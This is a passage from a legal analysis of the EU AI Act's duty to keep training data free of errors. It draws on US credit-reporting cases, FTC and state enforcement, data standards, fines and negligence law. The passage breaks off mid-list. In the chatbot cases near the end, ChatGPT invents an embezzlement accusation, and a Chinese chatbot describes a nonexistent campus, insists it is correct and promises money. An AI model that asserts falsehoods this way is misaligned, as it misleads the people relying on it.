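The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates companies that gather information on consumers and sell reports to lenders, employers and landlords. When they prepare a report, they must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. Unlike Article 10(3), this wording separates the aim, which is maximum possible accuracy, from the effort required, which is only reasonable procedures.

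Courts first ask whether the report was inaccurate. If it was correct, the consumer has no claim under this provision, however careless the company was. In Koropoulos v Credit Bureau, a federal appeals court in Washington held in 1984 that a report can fail the test if its statements are technically true but misleading. This test is broader than the ordinary meaning of "free of errors" in the AI Act, under which misleading but true records are mostly a matter for the rules on bias.

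The next question is whether the error resulted from unreasonable procedures. In Stewart v Credit Bureau, also in 1984, the same appeals court said judges should weigh the potential harm from an inaccuracy against the burden of preventing it. A bank may refuse a mortgage because a report wrongly lists an unpaid judgment, so that kind of error justifies considerable checking, whereas a misspelt street name justifies less.

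American courts disagree on who must prove what. Under Stewart, consumers must present evidence of a faulty procedure before the company has to defend its procedures, unless the error itself suggests a faulty one. For example, if a report gave two birth dates for the same person, a jury might infer that nobody had compared them.

Guimond v Trans Union (1995), from the federal appeals court for the western states, is more favourable to consumers. Trans Union's file on Renie Guimond contained errors, including that she was married, and the company took about a year to correct them all. The court held that a consumer makes a basic case by showing that the company prepared an inaccurate report. The company avoids liability if it proves that the error occurred despite reasonable procedures, and a jury should nearly always decide whether they were reasonable. This is close to the position in the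 Bulgarian case, although the American court had no accountability clause to rely on.

A company that buys data from a contractor still has a duty to check it. In Dennis v BEH-1 (2008), the same western appeals court considered an Experian report that wrongly listed a court judgment against a tenant who had settled with his landlord. A contractor had misread the court file, and it repeated the mistake when Experian asked it to look again after the tenant complained. The judges pointed out that Experian could have caught the error by checking a court register that was free to read online. An AI developer does something similar when it sends a disputed label back to the annotator who got it wrong.

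Cortez v Trans Union (2010) shows how courts apply the balance when the harm is serious and the check is easy. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom American businesses may not deal. Trans Union sold an extra service that checked consumers against the list. When Sandra Cortez tried to buy a car in 2005, the dealer received an alert linking her to Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian on the list. The women were born 27 years apart. Trans Union had Cortez's birth date in its file, and the list gave Cortes Quintero's, but the software compared only names.

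Trans Union argued that the alert was accurate because it only reported a possible match. The appeals court in Philadelphia rejected this, holding that maximum possible accuracy "requires more than merely allowing for the possibility of accuracy". A company therefore cannot meet the duty by labelling information as doubtful when it already holds the data that would remove the doubt. The European taskforce reached a similar view of ChatGPT's warnings, although nobody knows how to make a language model reliably truthful, while comparing two dates takes a few lines of code.

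The jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for her losses and $750,000 in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $100,000. A negligent company pays for the consumer's actual harm and legal costs. Only a wilful breach allows punitive damages, and it also lets each consumer claim between $100 and $1,000 without proof of loss instead of actual damages. The Supreme Court held in Safeco v Burr (2007) that "wilful" includes reckless breaches, where a company runs an unjustifiably high risk of breaking the law. A company that follows a mistaken but reasonable reading of the statute is not reckless.

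In TransUnion v Ramirez, a jury awarded more than $60 million for a wilful breach of these rules. A car dealer had refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez in 2011 because his name resembled names on the Treasury's list. TransUnion was still matching by first and last name only, after the ruling in Cortez. Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files, and the jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. An appeals court reduced the total to about $40 million.

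In 2021 the Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that most of the group could not sue over the matching procedure. Federal courts hear claims only from people who have suffered a concrete harm, and TransUnion had sent businesses misleading reports about only 1,853 of the group's 8,185 members. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. The decision weakens Guimond, in which the consumer did not have to show that she had been refused credit. It did not overturn the finding that name-only matching was an unreasonable procedure.

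The federal consumer finance regulator also said in 2021 that matching records to people by name alone was unreasonable. It withdrew that opinion in 2025 along with dozens of others, but the court rulings stand.

The same mistake can easily get into training data. Suppose a developer labels X-rays from one hospital with later diagnoses from another. If it links the records by name, a healthy patient's X-ray may be labeled with a namesake's broken wrist. By the reasoning in Cortez, the developer would have no good defense if it had the birth dates and did not compare them. Under Stewart's balance, it would have more leeway if a further check required telephoning thousands of patients.

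US law on credit reports supports the middle readings of Article 10(3). American judges have applied the words "maximum possible" for half a century without requiring companies to run every technically available check. But the US statute also includes the word "reasonable", which Article 10(3) lacks.

### What American regulators expect of AI developers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, relies on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices because it has no law on AI data to enforce. A practice is deceptive if it misleads consumers about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it is likely to cause them substantial harm that they cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The unfairness test resembles the balance in Stewart.

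In December 2023 the FTC used the unfairness test against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used facial recognition in hundreds of shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. Staff had collected tens of thousands of images, many of them blurred stills from security cameras or phones. When a camera picked up a similar face, the software alerted employees, who followed customers, searched them or accused them in front of others. During one five-day period, a single image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops across the country, so most of those alerts must have been false. Staff also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

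The FTC did not accuse Rite Aid of missing a particular accuracy target. It listed omissions. According to its complaint, Rite Aid:

- did not ask how accurate the software was or test it before using it, although one vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy
- did not enforce standards for the quality of the images that staff added
- did not train staff adequately to judge alerts
- did not track false alerts or check whether they were more common for some groups of people

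Rite Aid rejected the allegations and said it had run only a pilot in a limited number of shops, but it accepted a settlement that barred it from using facial recognition for security for five years and made it delete the images and any models built from them. If Rite Aid uses such a system again, it must test the system regularly and shut it down if the risks cannot be controlled.

The other two FTC cases were about advertising. IntelliVision, a Californian company, advertised its facial recognition software as free of racial and gender bias and trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the training images showed only about 100,000 people, and that the company had used computers to generate variants of those images. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the software's error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. The company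 needed evidence for its claims about the data and the results, though training on 100,000 faces was not itself an offence.

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint of April 2025, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text, which is barely better than chance if humans wrote half the texts. The underlying model had been trained or adapted only for academic writing, while Workado's customers wanted to check marketing copy and blog posts. Under Article 10(3), this would be a failure of relevance or representativeness, for which effort is no defence.

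Massachusetts examined model design more closely. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company that used AI to help decide on applications. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for discriminatory effects. One model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest had also trained models on past staff decisions that the attorney general called arbitrary and discretionary. Such records, like the bank's refusals of loans to women, may accurately show what was decided and still be poor training labels.

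| Case | Main omission alleged | What the settlement requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rite Aid, 2023 | No accuracy tests before or after deployment; poor images | Five-year ban, deletion, then regular tests of any new system |
| IntelliVision, 2024 | No adequate evidence for claims about bias and training data | Reliable, documented testing before any such claim |
| Workado, 2025 | Advertised accuracy never established for general text | Reliable evidence for accuracy claims, and keeping that evidence |
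| Earnest, 2025 | No tests for discriminatory effects; labels from discretionary decisions | Written AI governance rules and regular fair-lending tests |

The regulators treated testing as the minimum, and the tests had to match the way people would use the system. Rite Aid needed to know how its software performed on grainy images from real shops, and Workado needed results for ordinary prose. Both companies had relied on someone else's software without establishing that it suited the task. None of the regulators set a maximum error rate or required a company to check every record.

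All four cases settled, so no judge tested the regulators' theories, and the orders bind only the companies that agreed to them. The allegations also concern unusually poor conduct. They give a fair idea of what would fall below a duty of best efforts, since a provider that never measured its error rate cannot claim that the rate was as low as possible. They are much less useful to a provider that tested, found 3% of its labels wrong, and has to decide whether to pay for another round of corrections.

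## Standards, records and penalties under the AI Act

Each member state's market surveillance authorities will enforce Article 10(3) once it applies. If an authority rechecks a sample of a detector's training images and finds 3% of the labels wrong, that figure alone does not prove that the provider breached a duty of effort. The authority also needs evidence of the steps the provider took and a measure of what the provider could have achieved.

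### Accepted good practice as the measure

Under Article 8, providers must meet the requirements for high-risk systems "taking into account" the intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The Act does not define the second phrase, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines the state of the art as the technical capability that rests on consolidated findings and that the field accepts as good practice. It need not include research that is still experimental. This definition does not bind a court, but an authority has little reason to interpret the phrase differently.

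Under this definition, a provider does not have to adopt a label-checking method that researchers published last month. It also cannot defend its methods just by showing that most companies use them, because accepted good practice can be better than common practice. Wang and colleagues found that many practitioners do not verify their data for accuracy, but those practitioners could hardly call rechecking a random sample experimental, because the method is old and well understood.

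Accepted practice changes, so a provider that keeps retraining its detector and selling new versions has to keep up with it. However, it would be unfair to judge a data set from 2027 by the methods of 2031. The development risk defence in product liability law uses a stricter standard, based on the most advanced knowledge available.

### The missing data standard

Under Article 40, if a provider follows a harmonised standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, until someone shows otherwise. A provider that uses another method must explain in its documentation how that method satisfies the Act. A standard would give authorities a list of steps to check, which is more precise than asking whether the provider did its best.

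Article 42 adds a narrower presumption for data that reflect the geographical, behavioural, contextual or functional setting in which people will use the system. If a detector's X-rays come from the kind of hospital that will buy it, authorities must presume that the provider has met Article 10(4), which requires data sets to take that setting into account. The presumption does not cover errors, so a data set from the right hospitals can still breach Article 10(3) if a tenth of its labels are wrong.

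The draft European standard prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of data sets, should cover errors. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards bodies, is writing it. Work began in September 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN. The draft defines metrics and methods for assessing the representativeness, relevance, completeness and "correctness" of data, which suggests that the standard will use correctness in place of the Act's "free of errors".

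*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025), by the mathematician who convenes the responsible working group, outlines the draft as it stood in June 2025. The draft covered raw data and annotations in separate chapters, each with a part on poisoning and a part on bias, so an X-ray and its label would go through separate checks. Other chapters covered governance, the release of a data set, and its maintenance and retirement. The last chapter dealt with the use of data sets, especially the "semantic independence" of testing data. A rule requiring such independence could catch duplicates like those in the tobacco archive.

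Davenport also said that the group was not standardising the Act's permission to use sensitive personal data for correcting bias, partly because nobody knew how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary". "To the best extent possible" raises the same difficulty, so the standard seems more likely to prescribe checks and records than a maximum error rate. The Commission's request allows this because it accepts specifications based on processes or methods. It also requires the standards to be proportionate and to consider the costs of small and medium-sized companies. Cost will therefore probably become part of the duty through the standard, although Article 10(3) never mentions it.

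#### When it might arrive

According to the European Parliament, the committee missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 it had published only one of the requested standards, on quality management, and the others were still in development. Work on the data standard was slow. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, listed the draft as unfinished in December 2025, with the note "More contributions needed". A later issue (2026) reported that after a three-day workshop in Delft, the group planned to send the text to the Commission by 15 June 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list published in Luxembourg, still included it among the drafts in July.

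The European Commission first checks whether a draft could qualify as a harmonised standard. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone from a participating country can comment and the national standards bodies vote. After publication, the Commission reviews the text again before citing it in the Official Journal, and only the citation creates the presumption of conformity (European Commission, *General FAQ*). To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the usual final vote whenever the enquiry result is positive, and to deal with the comments in the next version. The first edition of the data standard may therefore contain weaknesses that commenters have already pointed out.

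The quality management standard suggests how long the data standard might take. Its enquiry closed in January 2026 with too few votes in favour and 1,288 comments. Luxembourg's list showed it as published by July, while the Parliament's research service gives October, so publication came six to nine months after the enquiry closed. Enquiries on related documents lasted two to three months. At that speed, the data standard would have to enter its enquiry between December 2026 and April 2027 to be published before the duty starts in December 2027, and the Commission would still need time for its review. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so it may need another extension.

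If standards are late, Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" that create the same presumption. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the Commission proposed in October 2026 to clarify the use of this fallback across EU law and to set firmer deadlines for the standards it requests. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. The Commission's December 2025 workshops were for separate guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Guidelines on the data requirements would show how authorities are likely to read "possible", although the Court of Justice would not have to follow them.

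#### Who writes the standard

Delegating so much to private standards bodies is controversial because a technical committee will in effect decide how many checks a patient can expect. In July 2025, a non-governmental organisation complained that the Commission was not doing enough to keep the process transparent, inclusive and accountable. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of the finished standards was meaningful. But she encouraged it to press the bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

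Some independent evidence supports the finding about review. According to ETUC, the Commission asked for so many improvements to a draft on cybersecurity in 2025 that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The concern about openness also has a basis, since confidentiality rules cover drafts while the committee works on them. Finished standards are easier to obtain. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing harmonised standards.

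### Documents a provider can use now

A provider preparing for 2027 can already consult several documents on data quality. None of them creates a presumption of conformity with Article 10(3), but an authority could treat them as evidence of accepted good practice.

| Document | Content | Status | Presumption for Article 10(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18284 | Creating, measuring and managing data sets | Draft | Once the Commission cites the final version |
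| EN 18286 | Quality management by AI providers | Published in 2026 | No |
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Process for ensuring data quality, including labelling | International standard of 2024; European enquiry closed in April 2025 | No |
| CEN/CLC/TR 18115 | Overview of standards on data for AI | Published in November 2024 | No |
| ETSI TR 104 180 | 18 data quality metrics | Published in 2026 | No |

ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for machine learning. Part 4 describes how organisations of any size can manage data quality work, including the labelling of training data, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*. CEN and CENELEC have considered adopting it as a European standard. The Lithuanian standards body, LSD, lists an enquiry from 31 January to 3 April 2025 on its page *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4*. Adoption would make the text a European standard but not a harmonised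 one. The committee has also proposed adopting ISO's general management standard for AI, while writing a separate standard to match the Act. In its request, the Commission tells the drafters not to build on international standards unless they fit the Act's purpose.

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) has published 18 formulas for scoring a data set. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that they cover basic quality (such as completeness, accuracy and duplicates), usability, fairness and privacy. The working group tried them on two public data sets. Sensor readings from aircraft engines scored well, but a US census data set that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year scored poorly on fairness and privacy. It labels about 31% of the men as high earners but only 11% of the women, and age, race, sex and country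 together were enough to identify some individuals.

These results have different consequences under the Act. If the census recorded everyone's income correctly, the gap between men and women would concern the rules on bias, not the duty to keep data free of errors. Replacing exact ages with age bands would improve the privacy score but make the data less precise, a trade-off that recital 67 allows. Most importantly, a score alone does not establish whether a provider met its duty, because an authority that learns that 97% of the labels are correct still does not know whether the provider could have reached 99%.

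### China's pass rates

Chinese rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) contain numerical thresholds. They also changed from requiring a result to requiring an effort, as the EU had done in its own negotiations. The first draft, from April 2023, required providers to be able to guarantee the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data. The final Interim Measures of July 2023 require them to take "effective measures" to improve the quality of the data and strengthen those four properties. "Effective" is a weaker standard than "best", because a provider can take one effective measure and leave a better one unused.

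The numbers are in a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, from the national cybersecurity standards committee. It became the basis for a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. Under the 2024 document, a provider must not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The provider then tests its whole collection:

- People check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass.
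- Software, such as keyword filters and classifiers, checks a random sample of at least 10% of the collection, and at least 98% must pass.

If 96% of a sample of 4,000 items pass, the margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points, however large the collection. But in a collection of a billion items, a 4% failure rate means 40 million items that fail.

An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks. Most of these concern harmful content, such as threats to state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. Inaccuracy is a listed risk only for services with special security needs, such as medical information. The tobacco archive could easily pass despite its many wrong labels, because labelling a memo as a letter is inaccurate but not harmful. For labels used to train a model to do its task, the document requires manual spot checks of each batch and relabelling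 where the content is inaccurate, but it sets no pass rate.

Thresholds like these are predictable, and an inspector can check them in a few days, but a provider that has met them has no reason to improve further. Under Article 10(3), a provider that could cheaply get from 96% to 99% has not done its best if it stops at 96%, so a fixed rate could serve as a minimum but not as the whole duty. It would also ignore how the errors are distributed.

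### The provider's records

The authority's main evidence will be the provider's own technical documentation. Article 11 requires the provider to prepare it before a system goes on sale, and the provider must keep it for ten years afterwards. Under Annex IV, it must describe where the data sets came from and how they were selected, labelled and cleaned. It must also describe the validation and testing data and include dated and signed test reports. Small companies may use a simplified form.

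Annex IV does not expressly require an error rate, so a provider could describe its cleaning method without saying how many wrong labels remained. But Article 16 requires a provider to demonstrate, on an authority's reasoned request, that its system complies with the requirements. Where the requirement is a duty of effort, the provider must show the effort it made. Data protection law similarly makes the controller prove that its measures were appropriate. Because a fine is a punishment, however, the authority would probably still have to prove the breach before imposing one.

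A useful record for the detector might show that experts rechecked 4,000 labels and found 5% wrong, that the company then relabelled the categories with the most errors, and that experts found 3% wrong in a second sample. It would also give the estimated cost and benefit of a third round and the reason for not doing one. The authority could then question the company's decision to stop, instead of seeing only the final 3% error rate.

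### Checks before and after sale

The type of system determines whether an outsider sees the data before sale. Under Article 43, providers of most stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance and sign a declaration. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. That exception is hard to use as long as there is no data standard.

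Medical devices usually go through a notified body, a private organisation authorised by the state to assess products. For a fracture detector, this body also checks compliance with the AI Act. The provider must give the body full access to the training, validation and testing data where the assessment requires it, and the body must run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. If the body refuses a certificate because the training data are inadequate, it must explain what was wrong with them, and the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

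On paper, Article 74 addresses critics' complaint that authorities cannot verify what providers declare under self-assessment. Providers must give market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and data sets, remotely if appropriate, as far as the authorities' tasks require. An authority can get the source code only after exhausting the tests it can run with the data and documents. But it can count wrong labels in a random sample without source code, and the provider cannot dispute the result just by pointing to its declaration.

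The objection is stronger in practice. The Act requires providers to keep the documentation, but not the data sets, for ten years, and data protection law may require them to delete patients' images earlier. An authority also needs doctors or other experts to identify wrong labels, and there may be no right answer for a job applicant labelled "unsuitable". Several countries have been slow to set up their authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in national governance and assessment frameworks as a reason for changing the Act. Authorities will therefore be able to verify a few declarations thoroughly, mostly after a complaint or an accident, and will have to take the others on trust.

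### Data inside another company's model

Many providers will not have collected all their training data themselves. A start-up might take a general image model from a large AI company and train it further on 100,000 X-rays. It can check every X-ray, but it has never seen the millions of pictures the original model was trained on.

The Act does not clearly settle whether Article 10(3) covers those pictures. It defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters, and the original pictures were used that way, so a literal reading includes them. But the start-up would then have to show that they were relevant to wrist fractures. Relevance is an obligation of result, and holiday photographs would hardly meet it. On a more workable reading, Article 10(3) applies in full to the data that the provider itself uses to develop the system, and the provider deals with inherited weaknesses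 through its choice of model and its tests.

Even on that reading, ignorance is not a complete excuse, because what was possible for the provider depends partly on what it could have asked. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a component must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Under Article 53, providers of general-purpose AI models must give the businesses that build on them information about the training data, including its type, origin and curation. Models under a free and open-source licence are mostly exempt from this duty, but all providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. If one supplier answers questions and another refuses, an authority may ask why the provider chose the second.

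A provider may also use a finished model without training it, for example by writing instructions that make a chatbot rank job applicants. If developing a system involves no training, Article 10(6) applies the data requirements only to the testing data. The provider could argue that this describes its work. An authority could reply that the system still rests on a trained model, and that otherwise a company could avoid most of the duty by buying in data of unknown quality. The provider's argument fits the word "development" better, since the provider did not develop the model, but the outcome is uncertain. Guidelines under Article 96 are also supposed to cover Article 25, so they could address this question.

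In each of these cases, the testing data matter most, because they are what the provider can control. They have to be as free of errors as possible and new to the model. A provider that cannot see the original training data cannot rule out that its test images were among them. The safest solution is to test on unpublished images, such as recent X-rays from a partner hospital.

The authority faces the same obstacle when it investigates. If it cannot get information about a general-purpose model despite appropriate efforts, Article 75 allows it to ask the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, to enforce access.

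### Orders and fines

If an authority finds that a stand-alone system presents a risk and breaches the Act, Article 79 requires it to order the provider to bring the system into compliance, withdraw it or recall it within at most 15 working days. Few companies could relabel a large data set, retrain the model and test it again in that time, so a provider will often have to withdraw the system first and fix it later. If the provider does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system on its national market, and the other member states and the Commission have three months to object. For the fracture detector, the corresponding procedure in medical device law would normally apply instead.

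A provider can face such orders even if it has done its best. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a system compliant but still risky must require the provider to remove the risk. Following a harmonised standard does not prevent such orders either. If the provider followed the standard and the data are still inadequate, the authority reports the shortcoming in the standard, and the Commission can reconsider the citation that created the presumption of conformity.

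Article 99 also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching a provider's obligations, including the data requirements. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €30 million. Supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority's request has a lower maximum of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A company that sent an authority invented audit results, as Akorn sent invented drug data, could face both fines.

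For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks a fine of at most €60,000 for bad data. If the label review it skipped would have cost €50,000, the fine by itself is a weak deterrent, because the authority may never find out. Losing the right to sell its only product would do it much more harm. The 2026 amendments support extending the Act's relief for small firms, where appropriate, to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category.

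Article 99 lists the factors that determine the size of a fine. They apply to every kind of breach, but under several of them the regulator in effect assesses the provider's effort again.

| Factor | What it could mean for training data |
|---|---|
| Gravity, duration and consequences | How many patients the detector examined, and how many fractures it missed because of the wrong labels |
| Degree of responsibility, given the measures taken | Whether the provider sampled labels and used qualified annotators |
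| Financial benefit or avoided loss | The money saved by skipping a review |
| Intent or negligence | Whether the provider knew of the errors or should have known |
| Cooperation and how the breach came to light | Whether the provider reported the errors itself |
| Action to reduce the harm | Whether it warned hospitals and corrected the labels |
| Size, turnover and market share | A smaller fine for a start-up than for a large manufacturer |

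The Act expressly makes a company's size a factor in setting the fine, but Article 10(3) does not mention size. Similarly, Article 17, on quality management, lets a provider adapt its procedures to the size of its organisation but requires it to keep the rigour and level of protection needed to comply with the Act. This supports the view that a start-up owes patients the same care as a large company, although it can expect a milder penalty.

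It is less clear whether an authority can fine a provider that was not negligent. The GDPR lists intent and negligence among the factors for fines, and in Deutsche Wohnen (2023) the Court of Justice concluded from this that authorities may fine only intentional or negligent breaches. Article 99 of the AI Act lists almost the same factor, though it leaves the detailed rules on penalties to the member states. The question will seldom matter for errors in data, because a provider that took every step expected of it has usually not breached the duty. It could matter for relevance and representativeness, where a careful provider can still fall short. If the Court reasons as it did under the GDPR, such a provider might have to withdraw its system without paying a fine.

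When training data contains errors, the severity of the fine will often depend on what the provider knew. A company that received a list of 400 wrong labels and sold the detector without correcting them acted knowingly. A company that never checked a sample did not know its error rate, but it was negligent because any competent developer would have measured it. A company that checked a sample, corrected the errors it found and stopped at a 3% error rate for reasons it wrote down at the time is in the best position, even if the authority decides that it should have paid for another round of checks.

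## Negligence claims over bad data

Fines go to the state, so a patient whose broken wrist healed badly because a detector missed the fracture has to sue for compensation. The oldest basis for such a claim is negligence. In common-law countries she must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable developer would have taken, that this failure caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of damage. Most civil codes set similar conditions. Because negligence is judged by effort, a court would have to decide how much checking of the data was enough.

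### Who can claim

The duty of care is rarely in dispute when the harm is physical. Since MacPherson v Buick (1916) in New York and Donoghue v Stevenson (1932) in Britain, manufacturers have owed a duty of care to people they can foresee injuring, even those who bought nothing from them. A patient harmed by a faulty detector therefore does not need a contract with its manufacturer to sue for negligence.

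People who lose only money or an opportunity have weaker negligence claims. Many legal systems limit claims for purely financial loss, because one careless statement can cost an unlimited number of people money. If hiring software rejects an applicant because of bad training labels, the developer may have owed her no duty of care, although discrimination law may still help her.

People whose work ends up in the data also have difficulty establishing that they are owed a duty. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI, Inc.*, authors sued over the use of their books to train ChatGPT and included a claim for negligence. According to Howard and Russell (2024), the court dismissed that claim because the plaintiffs had not alleged that OpenAI owed them a legal duty to safeguard their works.

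### The cost of a precaution

The best-known formula for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 decision of the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. A tug's crew had been moving mooring lines in New York harbour when a barge full of flour broke loose, hit a tanker and began to leak. The barge's attendant had been ashore since the previous afternoon, so nobody noticed the leak in time to save the barge. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for the sinking.

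Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the injury, *L*. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand accepted that an attendant must be able to go ashore at times. But the harbour was crowded and barges were constantly being moved, so the court held that someone should have been aboard during daylight working hours.

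For training data, *P* × *L* has to include everyone the precaution would have protected, because a better data set helps every patient. Suppose a third round of label checks costs €50,000 and would prevent one serious missed fracture, with an average harm of €20,000, in every 40,000 X-rays. If the detector will read 200,000 X-rays, the checks would prevent five injuries worth €100,000, and skipping them would be negligent. If it will read only 50,000, the expected harm is €25,000, and the developer may skip them. If the detector sells better than expected, the developer may therefore have a duty to run checks that it could reasonably skip at launch.

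Under the British test of gross disproportion, the developer with 50,000 X-rays might have to carry out the third round too. If a court set the limit at three times the expected harm, the developer would have to spend up to €75,000.

Courts seldom have figures like these. Hand conceded two years later, in Moisan v Loftus, that the factors can hardly ever be measured. For training data, the main unknown is how often wrong labels lead to missed fractures, and a developer cannot estimate this until it has measured its error rate. The formula therefore most strongly supports the cheapest check, a random sample, which costs little. Without it, the developer cannot claim that further checks were not worth their cost.

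### When a whole industry is careless

A developer may reply that nobody else in its industry checks labels more thoroughly. Hand (1932) rejected a similar defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, 15 years before the barge case. In March 1928 two tugs, the Montrose and the Hooper, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when two of the barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The crews could have heard the storm warnings and taken shelter if they had had radio receivers. Few tug owners had installed them, although a suitable set was cheap.

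Hand acknowledged that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. But he added that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". The court held the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radios.

Rechecking a sample of labels is cheap and easily available, like the radio in The T.J. Hooper. An expert witness could truthfully say that many firms skip it, but under Hand's reasoning that evidence would not protect a firm whose data contained errors that a sample would have revealed. The reasoning helps claimants less with newer or more expensive methods, because the radio was already cheap and worked well when the barges sank.

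### Rulings on what chatbots say

No court appears to have decided whether a developer was negligent in checking its training data. In the closest cases, which concern false statements by chatbots, judges considered how carefully the company had acted overall.

#### Walters v OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by an American gun rights group. When he pasted in parts of the complaint, he got an accurate summary. When he then supplied a link, ChatGPT first answered that it could not open documents, but after repeated attempts it stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. The suit contained no such accusation, as Riehl established within about 90 minutes.

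Walters sued for defamation, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The court gave three independent reasons, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, given the warnings he had seen. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone met the stricter test for public figures. He had also admitted that the statement had not harmed him.

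The test for negligence was what a reasonable publisher with normal professional skill would have done, and Walters offered no evidence of that standard. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make mistakes. The court said this would be strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors, and Walters did not contest this.

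The same reasoning would protect a provider that knows only that some of its labels must be wrong, but not one that knows which labels are wrong and does not correct them.

Goldman, a law professor who found the lawsuit very weak, warns that relying on industry practice favours the largest company, which in effect sets its own standard. Under The T.J. Hooper, a court can find a company negligent even if it followed industry practice, but the claimant must supply evidence. A seriously injured claimant would need an expert to testify about which data checks were available, what they cost and which ones OpenAI omitted.

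#### Moffatt v Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. It answered that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

In February 2024 a small claims tribunal in British Columbia found Air Canada liable to a customer, Moffatt, for negligent misrepresentation, meaning a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies and loses money. Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The tribunal also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. It concluded that Air Canada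 had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

The tribunal needed little evidence of carelessness. The chatbot's task was narrow, and the airline had written the correct answer itself, so a simple comparison would have revealed the mistake. Riehl, by contrast, had asked a general chatbot about a document it could not read, and he did not believe the answer. The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that judges will expect more accuracy from systems with a narrow purpose and known correct answers. A fracture detector has a narrow purpose, though the correct answer is sometimes uncertain.

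#### The Hangzhou ruling

In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a Chinese chatbot about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, the chatbot insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. He sued the company behind it for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in a ruling published in December 2025, and neither side appealed.

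The court classed the chatbot as a service and not a product, so Liang had to prove fault. It then distinguished three duties, described in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026):

- The company must review strictly for content that the law prohibits.
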